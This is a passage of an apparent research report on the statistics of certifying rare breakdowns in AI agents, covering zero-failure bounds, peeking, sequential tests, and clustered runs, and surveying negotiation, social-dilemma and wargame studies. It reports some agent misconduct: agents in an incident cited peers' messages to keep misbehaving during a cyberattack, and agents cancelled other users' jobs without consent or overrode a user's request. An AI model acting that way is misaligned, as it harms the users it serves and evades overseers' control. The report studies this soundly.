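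Choosing a "neutral" prior doesn't solve the developer's problem, because different neutral priors give different limits. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The uniform prior gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the reaction rate, about the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice meant to assume little, gives about 1.1%. Other symmetric priors put more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. The clean record rules out the rates near 100% and leaves the weight near zero, so these priors can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes.

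Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on real knowledge. The older contrast agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. They use this rate as the prior's average and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. This prior is reasonable only if the new agent resembles the old one.

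Earlier tests of an AI agent could supply a prior in the same way, but they may be worth much less once conditions change. In a numerical example about autonomous vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions could replace only about 120 under the new ones. That figure depends on assumptions about how similar the two settings are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also warn that Bayesian results can be extremely optimistic if assessors wrongly assume that the tests are independent.

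An upper limit shows how high the rate might be, but it isn't a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. They put the child's chance of having the disorder at 1.8% when they used the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, and at 5.3% when they used the average of their posterior distribution. The upper limit, though supposedly cautious, made the danger look smaller. Similarly, a forecast of the number of breakdowns in a million encounters should use the posterior average.

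### When the developer may stop

A developer using the zero-failure bound can watch the results and stop at any time, provided that every episode from the first has been clean and the developer makes no claim after a breakdown. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the bound doesn't fall below it until there have been 299 clean episodes in a row. The chance of that is just under 5%, however often the developer looks.

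The guarantee fails if the developer carries on after a breakdown and stops once the numbers look good. For example, any one of these results would put the Clopper-Pearson upper bound below 1%:

- no breakdowns in 299 episodes
- at most one in 473
- at most two in 628

A system with a true rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of meeting each condition. But if the developer checks at all three points and accepts the first success, the chance of wrongly approving the system is about 9%, and it rises further with more checks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for dangerous abilities in AI agents, makes the same point about its zero-failure certificate. If the evaluator chooses the acceptance rule after seeing results, or may also approve an agent after a failure, the combined rule needs its own calculation.

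Statisticians call this habit peeking. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) measures its effect in 10,000 simulated experiments with a fair coin. An analyst who tested for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, with a 5% error rate each time, wrongly found bias in 16.5% of the experiments. A method designed for continuous checking made the same mistake in 3.1%.

Discarding failures weakens the evidence more. Suppose a developer runs batches of 300 episodes, discards any batch that contains a breakdown, and reports the first clean one as proof of a rate below 1%. If the true rate is 1%, each batch has a 4.9% chance of being clean, but ten batches have a 40% chance of including at least one clean one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a guide to arguing that a system is safe, notes that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests, so the claim has to be that the system passed them in succession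 with "no other failures".

Developers can make this mistake unintentionally when they see a breakdown, change the agent's instructions and test again. The new version is a different system, so they can disregard the old version's failure, but then they can't count its clean episodes either. Rerunning only the scenario that failed shows nothing about how the new version handles the others. If the changes have no effect, ten rounds of fixing and retesting are equivalent to running the ten batches.

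The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% chance of error among the versions in advance, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second and so on. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the first version then needs about 3,700 clean episodes, the second 4,400 and the third 5,100. The developer must also report every version and every breakdown.

### Sequential tests that remain valid

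A developer who wants to continue after a breakdown, or stop early, needs a rule that allows for this from the start. The oldest such rule is Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. It compares two rates, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and stops when the evidence for one over the other passes a threshold. According to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), it needs far fewer runs on average than a test of fixed size, but the developer must choose the stopping rule in advance. More recent "anytime-valid" methods let the developer stop at any time and for any reason.

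*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains these methods through a betting game. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets against the claim that the breakdown rate is at least 1 in 1,000. The gambler's money grows by 0.05% after each clean episode and falls by about half after each breakdown. If the claim is true, the gambler makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop testing as soon as the gambler reaches \$20 and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

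With no breakdowns, this takes 5,993 episodes, twice as many as the zero-failure bound requires. Each breakdown adds about 1,385 more. A bolder gambler, whose money grows by 0.1% after each clean episode, would reach \$20 after 2,998 episodes, but would lose 99.9% of the money in a single breakdown and need about 6,900 more clean episodes to recover. The developer has to choose the size of each bet before seeing the result.

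Running such a game against every possible rate gives the developer a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however long the test runs. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses confidence sequences to evaluate agents in games with hidden information, because ordinary confidence intervals aren't valid when results are checked repeatedly.

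Bayesian methods may offer a developer an easier solution, but only under certain conditions. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) accepts that planned peeking doesn't affect Bayesian inference if the prior represents the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayesian tests are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. Whatever the prior, a Bayesian analysis also can't correct for a breakdown that the developer leaves out of the record.

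In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the betting method for developers who fix failures as they find them. They bound the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. The developer can count a failure as already seen if existing fixes would deal with it. The bound also applies to the overall failure rate only if the fixes work and don't cause new problems.

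Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 categories. They drew sessions from this set at random and needed 3,045 on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. A system that never failed would need only 29 episodes for a 10% bound, but here new kinds of failure kept appearing.

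## Why repeated runs count for less than independent tests

The zero-failure bound is valid only if every episode is an independent draw from the scenario distribution. Developers often write a limited number of scenarios and run each one many times. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios 50 times each, and all 5,000 episodes end well. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.06% on the breakdown rate. But if 2% of all possible scenarios break down every time, there is a 13% chance that the developer's 100 scenarios include none of them. A system with a breakdown rate of 2% could therefore pass the test and appear to have a rate below 0.06%.

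### What counts as one test

In multi-agent tests, each pairing of models faces many scenarios, each scenario has many episodes, and each episode contains many turns. Results that share a scenario or a pairing tend to be similar, so the developer needs new examples of whatever the claim covers, such as new scenarios for a claim about scenarios in general.

| Claim | What the developer must sample afresh |
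|---|---|
| These two agents rarely break down in this scenario | Episodes |
| These two agents rarely break down in situations of this kind | Scenarios |
| Agents rarely break down, whichever counterpart they meet | Pairings of models |
| Agents will still rarely break down after updates | Model versions |

Turns are never separate tests. Later messages respond to earlier ones, so 1,000 conversations of 20 messages provide 1,000 tests, not 20,000.

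Agents that interact also count for less than independent tests. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget in pairs for 30 rounds. The copies' answers to a personality questionnaire shifted more between the start and the end than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group of eight is a single observation. Copies that spent the same effort writing alone showed about three-quarters of the extra shift, so conversation itself may explain only a small part of it. Even so, agents that answer each other's messages share one history, which is enough reason to count each group as one observation.

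Rewording a scenario doesn't necessarily make it a new one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one unit, because they share the same topic and difficulty.

### How much a repeated run is worth

The within-scenario correlation $r$ measures how similar the outcomes are when the same scenario is run repeatedly. It is 0 if the choice of scenario makes no difference and 1 if the scenario alone determines the outcome. When breakdowns are rare, $r$ is roughly the chance that a scenario will break down on the next run if it has just broken down.

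If a developer runs each scenario $m$ times, the variance of the observed breakdown rate is larger than it would be for the same number of independent episodes by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\,r .$$

This factor is the design effect, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective number of independent episodes. With 100 scenarios, 50 runs of each and $r = 0.5$, this is

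$$\frac{5{,}000}{1 + 49 \times 0.5} \approx 196 ,$$

so the rough zero-failure bound is 3/196, or 1.5%, rather than 0.06%. If the scenario alone decides the outcome, the 5,000 episodes are worth only 100 and the bound is 3%.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same questions, usually 64 times, and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 for maths problems that differed only in the details filled into a shared template. At that level, 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. For coding tasks from the same software project, the correlation was only about 0.035. All these figures are for ordinary right and wrong answers, and the correlation for rare bargaining breakdowns could be quite different.

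When there are no breakdowns, the formula is only approximate because the bound also depends on how the risk is spread across scenarios. Suppose 3% of scenarios break down half the time and the rest never do. The average breakdown rate is 1.5%, $r$ is about 0.5, and the chance of seeing no breakdowns is about 5%, so the formula's bound of 1.5% is correct. If the scenarios' breakdown rates instead follow a beta distribution with the same $r$, the bound falls to about 0.7%, because some scenarios break down only occasionally and repeated runs are good at catching these. The first pattern is the worst case, so 1.5% is a safe bound if $r$ really is 0.5.

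But $r$ can't be estimated from a clean record, because every scenario has the same result. Even with some failures, the estimate can be misleading. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, warns that a standard model fitted to weakly clustered yes-or-no data can give an estimate of zero clustering. Without good outside evidence about $r$, the cautious choice is to assume it is 1 and count only the scenarios.

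### Few scenarios or many

The table shows four ways to allocate 5,000 episodes, with no breakdowns in any of them. The last column gives the 95% upper bound on the breakdown rate for any one scenario, based only on that scenario's runs.

| Design | Effective number of episodes if $r = 0.5$ | Rough bound on the overall rate | Bound for one scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scenarios, 500 runs each | 20 | 15% | 0.6% |
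| 100 scenarios, 50 runs each | 196 | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 5 runs each | 1,667 | 0.18% | 45% |
| 5,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 5,000 | 0.06% | 95% |

Running a few scenarios many times shows how reliable the agents are in those scenarios, while running many scenarios a few times each shows how often the agents fail across the whole distribution. For question-and-answer tests, NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

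If the 100 scenarios are the only ones that matter, for example because the agents may not be used in any others, then 5,000 episodes without a failure do show that the average failure rate across those scenarios is below 0.06%. This bound does not apply to scenarios outside the list.

For claims about a wider population, new scenarios are usually the better investment. Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of an average score into two parts. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks, $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of one task, and an evaluator runs $n$ tasks $T$ times each, the variance of the average is

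$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT} .$$

With a fixed budget of $nT$ runs, the variance from differences between runs stays the same, and only more tasks can reduce the variance from differences between tasks. If tasks vary five times as much as runs do, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Qiu measured a similar effect on real maths problems. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten.

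Some repetition still helps to separate bad luck from scenarios that reliably cause breakdowns, and running 2,500 scenarios twice each would be a reasonable compromise. At $r = 0.5$, these 5,000 episodes count as about 3,333 independent ones, which gives a bound of 0.09%. The developer could also rerun any scenario that produced a breakdown, as long as the extra runs are left out of the overall rate.

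### How pairings multiply

$K$ models can form $K(K+1)/2$ pairings, including each model with a copy of itself. Ten models give 55 pairings, or 100 if it matters which model buys and which sells. Showing that each of the 55 has a breakdown rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent episodes per pairing with no breakdowns, or 165,000 in total.

Even then, if all 55 pairings had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, nearly three would pass by luck on average. A developer who wants 95% confidence in all 55 bounds at once needs about 7,000 clean episodes per pairing, or 385,000 in total. Comparisons between models have the same problem. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair without correcting for multiple comparisons, 19% of the simulations produced at least one false difference.

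The 55 pairings also aren't independent. Each model takes part in ten of them, so one that rarely changes its position could cause breakdowns in all ten. If the developer wants to predict how an eleventh model will behave, the relevant sample size is ten, or effectively less if several of the models come from the same company.

Updating one of the ten models means retesting ten pairings, and mixing results from old and new versions can spoil a comparison. Zheng and colleagues disclose that they ran their DeepSeek agents under one model name in the runs with interaction and another in the runs without it, and that they did not record the exact versions. Any difference between those two groups could come from a change of model rather than from the interaction.

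### Breakdowns that arrive together

Dependence matters after deployment too. Suppose agents that share one model have 1,000 encounters a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down, so that on average one breaks down each day. If the encounters are independent, the chance of ten or more breakdowns on a given day is about 1 in 9 million.

Now suppose that breakdowns happen only under an unusual market condition, which arises on one day in 500 and makes each encounter fail half the time. The average is still one breakdown a day, but the breakdowns come about 500 at a time. The chance of at least one such day in a year is about 52%. Calculating the risk of a bad day from the average rate, as if the encounters were independent, would badly underestimate it. Testing could easily miss the problem too, because a developer who runs all 5,000 episodes under the same market conditions has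 sampled only one set of conditions, however varied the scenarios are.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes two ways failures could spread across many copies of a model. Agents might pick up bad behaviour from each other, or something in their shared environment might trigger it in all of them. During a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, and one of them cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that it is unclear how strong this influence is, because the agents that found the messages were probably misbehaving already.

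Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations don't prove that the models share a flaw, since some questions are hard for any forecaster. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. The cause matters less for the risk of simultaneous breakdowns, because a market condition that is hard for every model would also make many encounters fail at once.

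### Methods that allow for grouping

A scenario-level bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a breakdown rate by resampling whole scenarios. The analyst draws scenarios at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and keeps all the runs for each one. The analyst recalculates the breakdown rate and repeats the process thousands of times to see how much the rate varies. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method for 15 tasks with five runs each. Intervals calculated as if every run were independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower, so they overstated the precision of the results.

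Like the normal approximation, the bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0% when there are no breakdowns. It is also unreliable with few groups. In Qiu's experiments, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Using $r$ from earlier tests to widen the ordinary intervals raised this figure to between 93% and 98%.

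Hierarchical models estimate the overall rate and the differences between scenarios together. They base each scenario's estimate partly on its own results and partly on those of the others, which helps when each scenario has few runs. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models, intended to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that, of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian hierarchical model gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. The NIST guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also favours explicit statistical models, which can give more precise estimates than simple averages but need more assumptions. When there are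 no breakdowns, the result depends heavily on those assumptions, as the bounds of 0.7% and 1.5% for the same $r$ show.

Blocked permutation tests compare agents. Suppose a developer runs agents A and B on the same 100 scenarios. If the agents behave identically, swapping their labels within a scenario makes no difference on average. The developer can swap the labels in randomly chosen scenarios many times and see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. If B broke down more often than A in four scenarios and they tied in the other 96, one in eight relabellings would give a gap at least as large, however many times the developer ran each scenario. With six such scenarios, the figure would be about 3%. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also shuffled labels within scenarios to compare models that had answered every prompt five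 times.

Official guidance supports varied scenarios but doesn't yet cover breakdown rates directly. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that more diverse test items support broader conclusions, and advises evaluators to balance the number of items and repeat trials against their budget. But it explicitly excludes tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, and it also excludes the interpretation of results.

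## How many runs negotiation and social-dilemma experiments use

Experimenters who study negotiating agents usually want to know which model gets better deals or which instructions help, and they choose the number of runs accordingly. A condition (one combination of agents, scenario and instructions) often has 20 runs or fewer. If all 20 end in agreement, the true breakdown rate could still be as high as 14%.

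### Negotiations among several parties

Scoreable games are exercises for teaching negotiation, in which each party has a private score for every possible deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues turned them into a test for language models in 2024. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 14 models.

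Six parties negotiate over five issues in a construction project, such as the height of a tower. They propose deals for 24 rounds, and then the lead party makes a final proposal, which succeeds if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the two that hold a veto. In the base game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass this test and 12 satisfy all six parties, so a failure is always a breakdown in negotiation rather than a correct decision to make no deal.

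Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran each setting 20 times. In the base game, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55% of runs, Qwen2.5-72B in 85% and the best model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, in 95%. The best model therefore failed once in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Even the gap between 55% and 85% is not conclusive, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

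The same problem affects their test of the instructions. The full instructions tell agents to do four things, such as plan ahead and consider what the others want, and the experimenters tried all 16 combinations of keeping or removing each one. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, which is far too wide to be chance. Qwen2.5-72B's ranged from 80% to 95%, which is less variation than would be expected from chance alone, so these results give no evidence that the instructions affected that model.

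When every party was greedy, Qwen2.5-72B's success rate fell from 85% to 15%. But when only one party other than the lead was greedy, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 80%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties may have conceded earlier. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since it would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time.

The test includes five games, and a model's rank depends heavily on which one it plays. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of base games but in none of its 20 runs of the third alternative game, where Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80%. All five games concern construction projects, and two of them use the same scores. The sample for a claim about negotiations in general is therefore at most five scenarios.

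*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people in a trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, each blue chip the first gives the second creates 70 cents of value, which they can share if the second pays in green chips. The players take turns making proposals, nine in all.

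The study recruited 216 people. It had three versions of the game, with two, three or four colours, and 24 groups played each version twice, for 144 games in total. The experimenters then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs that estimate the other players' values from their decisions. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and language models up to 62%. Across the three versions, the Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%.

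Average gains were similar, but behaviour differed. The language models made cautious offers that other language models usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer but were rejected more often, and the Bayesian agents made selfish offers that often failed. Experimenters who measured only average gains would have missed this difference, which could matter a great deal if each rejection risked a conflict.

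After a rejected offer, the players can try again on the next turn, so a rejection is not a breakdown. The 1,296 proposals made by people are not separate tests either. Each version had 48 games, so observing no failures on a yes-or-no measure would give an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate. Each group of people played two of those games, so counting only the 24 groups would give a more cautious bound of 12% for people.

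### Negotiations over prices and contracts

Two-party negotiations are shorter, so experimenters can run more of them. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine language models. In each, a buyer who knows how strong demand will be negotiates a quantity and a payment with a seller who doesn't. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in a Bayesian equilibrium, where each side updates its beliefs from the other's offers.

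The weakest models settled faster than the strongest, in 2.75 rounds rather than 3.25, but captured less of the possible value, 91.0% rather than 98.9%, not counting the cost of delay. They also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest.

About 108 of the 9,840 negotiations ended without a deal, an overall agreement rate of 98.9%. If all the negotiations were independent, this would put the average failure rate between 0.9% and 1.3%. But they belong to ten sets of experiments, which varied the pairings, the agents' patience and whether they could exchange messages. The smallest set has at most 984 negotiations, and each set includes several conditions, so one pairing could fail much more often than the average.

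A Yale-led team used a more regular design in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which gives 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated once over each of 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds. A deal was possible for 400 of the products and impossible for the other 200.

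If a pairing had reached agreement on all 400 products with a possible deal, the upper bound on its breakdown rate would have been 0.75%. Each of the study's five price bands contains about 80 such products per pairing, so the bound for a band with no breakdowns would be 3.7%.

The tournament reveals patterns in average behaviour. The model that gained the most value also reached the most deals. It opened with very demanding prices and then conceded gradually. The most accommodating buyer captured the smallest share and reached the fewest deals. This is evidence that tougher bargaining doesn't always lead to more breakdowns, at least for these models and this protocol.

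The rare errors are harder to interpret. Where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3% of its negotiations as seller, and o3 never did. Each seller had 1,000 such negotiations, covering the same 200 products with each of five buyers. The upper bound on o3's error rate is therefore 0.3% if all 1,000 were independent, and 1.5% if the five negotiations over each product count as one observation. Where a deal was possible, every model accepted a loss in less than 1% of negotiations, and the team cautions that differences between models at that level could easily be due to chance.

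*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) has the largest total, with 115,125 simulated negotiations between freight brokers and the carriers who transport the goods. It tests a formula that raises the broker's offers quickly when the price range is narrow and slowly when it is wide. The broker's target price can change during the talks, and a simple formula might then drop the offer below one already made. The paper's formula continues from the point on the new schedule of offers that matches the last offer, so the offers never fall.

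In 105,000 of the negotiations, both sides followed rules, with no language model involved. Another 3,375 were run to compare the formula with a language-model broker, and 6,750 to test it against language-model carriers. At most 10,125 negotiations, or 9%, therefore involved a language model. The formula and the language-model broker reached agreement about equally often.

The 105,000 rule-based runs give little evidence of how often a real carrier would walk away, because the experimenters set the rules for leaving in advance. One type of carrier, for example, leaves in the eighth round if the broker hasn't yet covered 60% of the price range. More runs would measure the effects of that rule more precisely without showing whether it is realistic. The language-model broker, whose behaviour does vary, faced each exact case ten times. If all ten runs reached agreement, the upper bound on the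 failure rate for that case would be 26%.

### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone acts that way. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If they play repeatedly, they can reward cooperation and punish defection. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this repeated game.

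In the repeated game, a mistake that is rare per move can cause breakdowns that are much more common per match. Suppose two agents play 200 rounds, and each begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Each also defects by accident once in 10,000 moves. The chance of at least one accident in a match is 4%, and the first accident starts a cycle of retaliation. A test of 20 such matches would miss the problem 45% of the time. One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea for one of their brokers, which sometimes concedes even when the carrier has conceded very little.

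Other experiments study a resource that several agents share. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, tested whether language-model agents could use one sustainably. More recent benchmarks include CoopEval, which covers ways to sustain cooperation, and DPBench, which covers when agents block one another from using a resource. In these experiments, a run with many decisions may have only one outcome of interest. If five agents fish the same lake for 12 months, they make 60 decisions about how much to catch, but the run gives only one result for whether the fish stock survives.

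Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, object that these benchmarks score points in a game, not results for a user. Their own 77 scenarios give agents everyday tasks in which different users' requests compete:

- Researchers share a limited budget of computing time on a language model.
- Programmers want their changes merged before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
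- Groups order food or book trips together.

The experimenters compared teams of agents, one per user, with a coordinator, a single agent serving all users. They usually ran each scenario 20 times for every model and arrangement. In the shared-budget scenarios, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. In the group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's special request in 88% of episodes, compared with 44% for teams.

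These gaps are large enough to establish with 20 runs of each scenario, but they are not breakdown rates. A coordinator can raise the group's total by cancelling one user's work, so a better total doesn't prove that every user could have done better. Some of the teams' losses also had little to do with conflict. When teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%.

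Stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without consent comes closer to the use of force. In the shared-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did it in about 400 usable episodes across 22 scenarios. The upper bound on Opus 5's rate is 0.75% if the episodes are independent, but 13% if only the scenarios are.

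The group orders had 100 episodes per scenario for each Claude model, which was enough to reveal some extreme behaviour. Sonnet 5 agents made at least 12 changes that went against the special request in 282 of 2,374 team episodes, and 519 in one of them. A random sample of 20 of the 2,374 episodes would have included that one less than 1% of the time.

Extremes can also move in a different direction from the average. When the experimenters gave explicit house rules to Opus 5 teams, the share of requests honoured rose from 44% to 58%, and the number of episodes with at least 12 unwanted changes fell from 115 to 80. But the largest number of unwanted changes in one episode rose from 55 to 165. A single worst case is weak evidence that the rules made extremes worse, but it shows that they didn't eliminate them.

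### What the smallest conditions could rule out

The last column of the table was calculated for this report. It gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate if every run in a study's smallest condition had been independent and had ended well. For studies that measured lost value, the bound would apply to a yes-or-no failure defined in advance, such as losing more than half the possible gains.

| Study | Agents and scenarios | Total episodes | Measure and result | Runs in the smallest condition | Calculated bound |
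|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, 2026 | 14 language models, 5 games | About 1,400 | No acceptable deal in the base game: 5% to 90% | 20 | 14% |
| Qian and colleagues, 2026 | People, language models and Bayesian agents, 3 versions of a game | 144 for people, replayed with AI agents | Gains lost with three colours: 41% by people, 38% by the best language models | 48 | 6% |
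| Liang and Xu, 2026 | 9 language models, one contract problem with varied settings | 9,840 | No agreement: 1.1% | At most 984 | 0.3% at best |
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026 | 5 language models, 600 products | 15,000 | Seller accepted a loss where no deal was possible: 0% to 2.3% | About 80 with a possible deal | 3.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Formulas and language models, 12 price ranges | 115,125, at most 10,125 with language models | Agreement rate: similar for the formula and the language-model broker | 10 | 26% |
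| Paliskara and colleagues, 2026 | 5 language models, 77 scenarios | About 37,000 in the main comparison | Value lost by teams with a shared budget: 70% for Opus 5, 88% for Sonnet 5 | 4 | 53% |

The smallest condition in *Worse Together*, which tests extra instructions for the programmers' agents, has four usable episodes per scenario. Technical failures also reduced the number of episodes in some larger conditions. In the shared-budget scenarios, errors at the model provider removed 101 of the 500 episodes planned for Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages, including every episode of three scenarios. If long disputes are more likely to trigger such errors, the missing episodes may be the most informative about breakdowns.

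### Why experimenters use so few runs

Multi-agent episodes are long because each agent has to read and respond to the others' messages. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens, or about 46 million per episode. At this rate, the 3,000 episodes without a failure needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 would take 138 billion tokens, and a bound of one in a million would take 138 trillion. Running all the arrangements once, one after another, takes about 370 hours.

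Experimenters also divide their runs among many conditions. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tabulate results for 70 combinations of model, game and instructions. Running each one 3,000 times would have taken 210,000 games instead of 1,400. *MAC-Bench* (2026), which tests teams of agents on 48 business and programming tasks, uses one episode for each combination of system, model and task. With five systems and two models, that makes 480 episodes of up to two hours each. The agents in each team share a goal, so the benchmark doesn't measure bargaining, but a bargaining test of similar complexity would take as much time and money to run.

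Experiments with people cost even more. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation cases, includes more than 25,000 negotiations between language models but only 167 sessions between people. In the chip-trading study, each person earned about $12 for playing two games. Bounding the failure rate of human players at 1 in 1,000 would take 4,500 people and about $55,000 in payments, even if every game were independent and none failed.

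Small samples can still be enough to compare averages, because every run adds information about the average. An effect as large as Qwen2.5-72B's fall from 85% to 15% is obvious after 20 runs of each condition. Small samples are much less useful for comparing rates of rare breakdowns, because most runs contain no breakdown. If one agent breaks down once in 1,000 episodes and another once in 10,000, there is a 98% chance that 20 runs of each will produce no breakdowns and so show no difference between the agents.

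### Large totals and small cells

The biggest tournament between language-model agents shows that a large total can include few runs of any one pairing. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then competed against each other. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where several of the researchers work, Axelrod's tournaments inspired the design, and the agents met in a round robin across several scenarios, from simple sales to complex contracts. Liang and Xu report 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

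If each entrant supplied one agent and every agent met every other, there were 40,755 pairings, with an average of 4.5 negotiations each, spread over several scenarios. If a particular pairing had four negotiations and none broke down, the upper bound on its breakdown rate would be 53%.

If all 182,812 negotiations had been independent and none had broken down, the upper bound on the overall breakdown rate would have been about 1 in 61,000. But the negotiations used only 286 sets of instructions, so the upper bound for agents with newly written instructions would have been about 1%, even if no negotiation had broken down.

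## How many runs escalation and conflict simulations use

Unlike most negotiation experiments, crisis simulations can show how often agents would use force, because the agents' options include threats, sabotage and attacks. These simulations also use few runs per condition, and their designers choose scenarios that make conflict likely.

### Eight nations over 14 days

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early wargame in which language models made every decision. Eight copies of the same model each led a fictional nation for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. Every turn, each agent wrote private reasoning, sent messages and chose from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model then summarised the consequences for everyone.

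The wargame had three starting scenarios. One was neutral, one began just after an invasion and one just after a cyberattack. The experimenters ran each of five models, all long since superseded, ten times from each scenario, for a total of 150 simulations. They stopped each simulation at 14 turns because longer runs cost too much.

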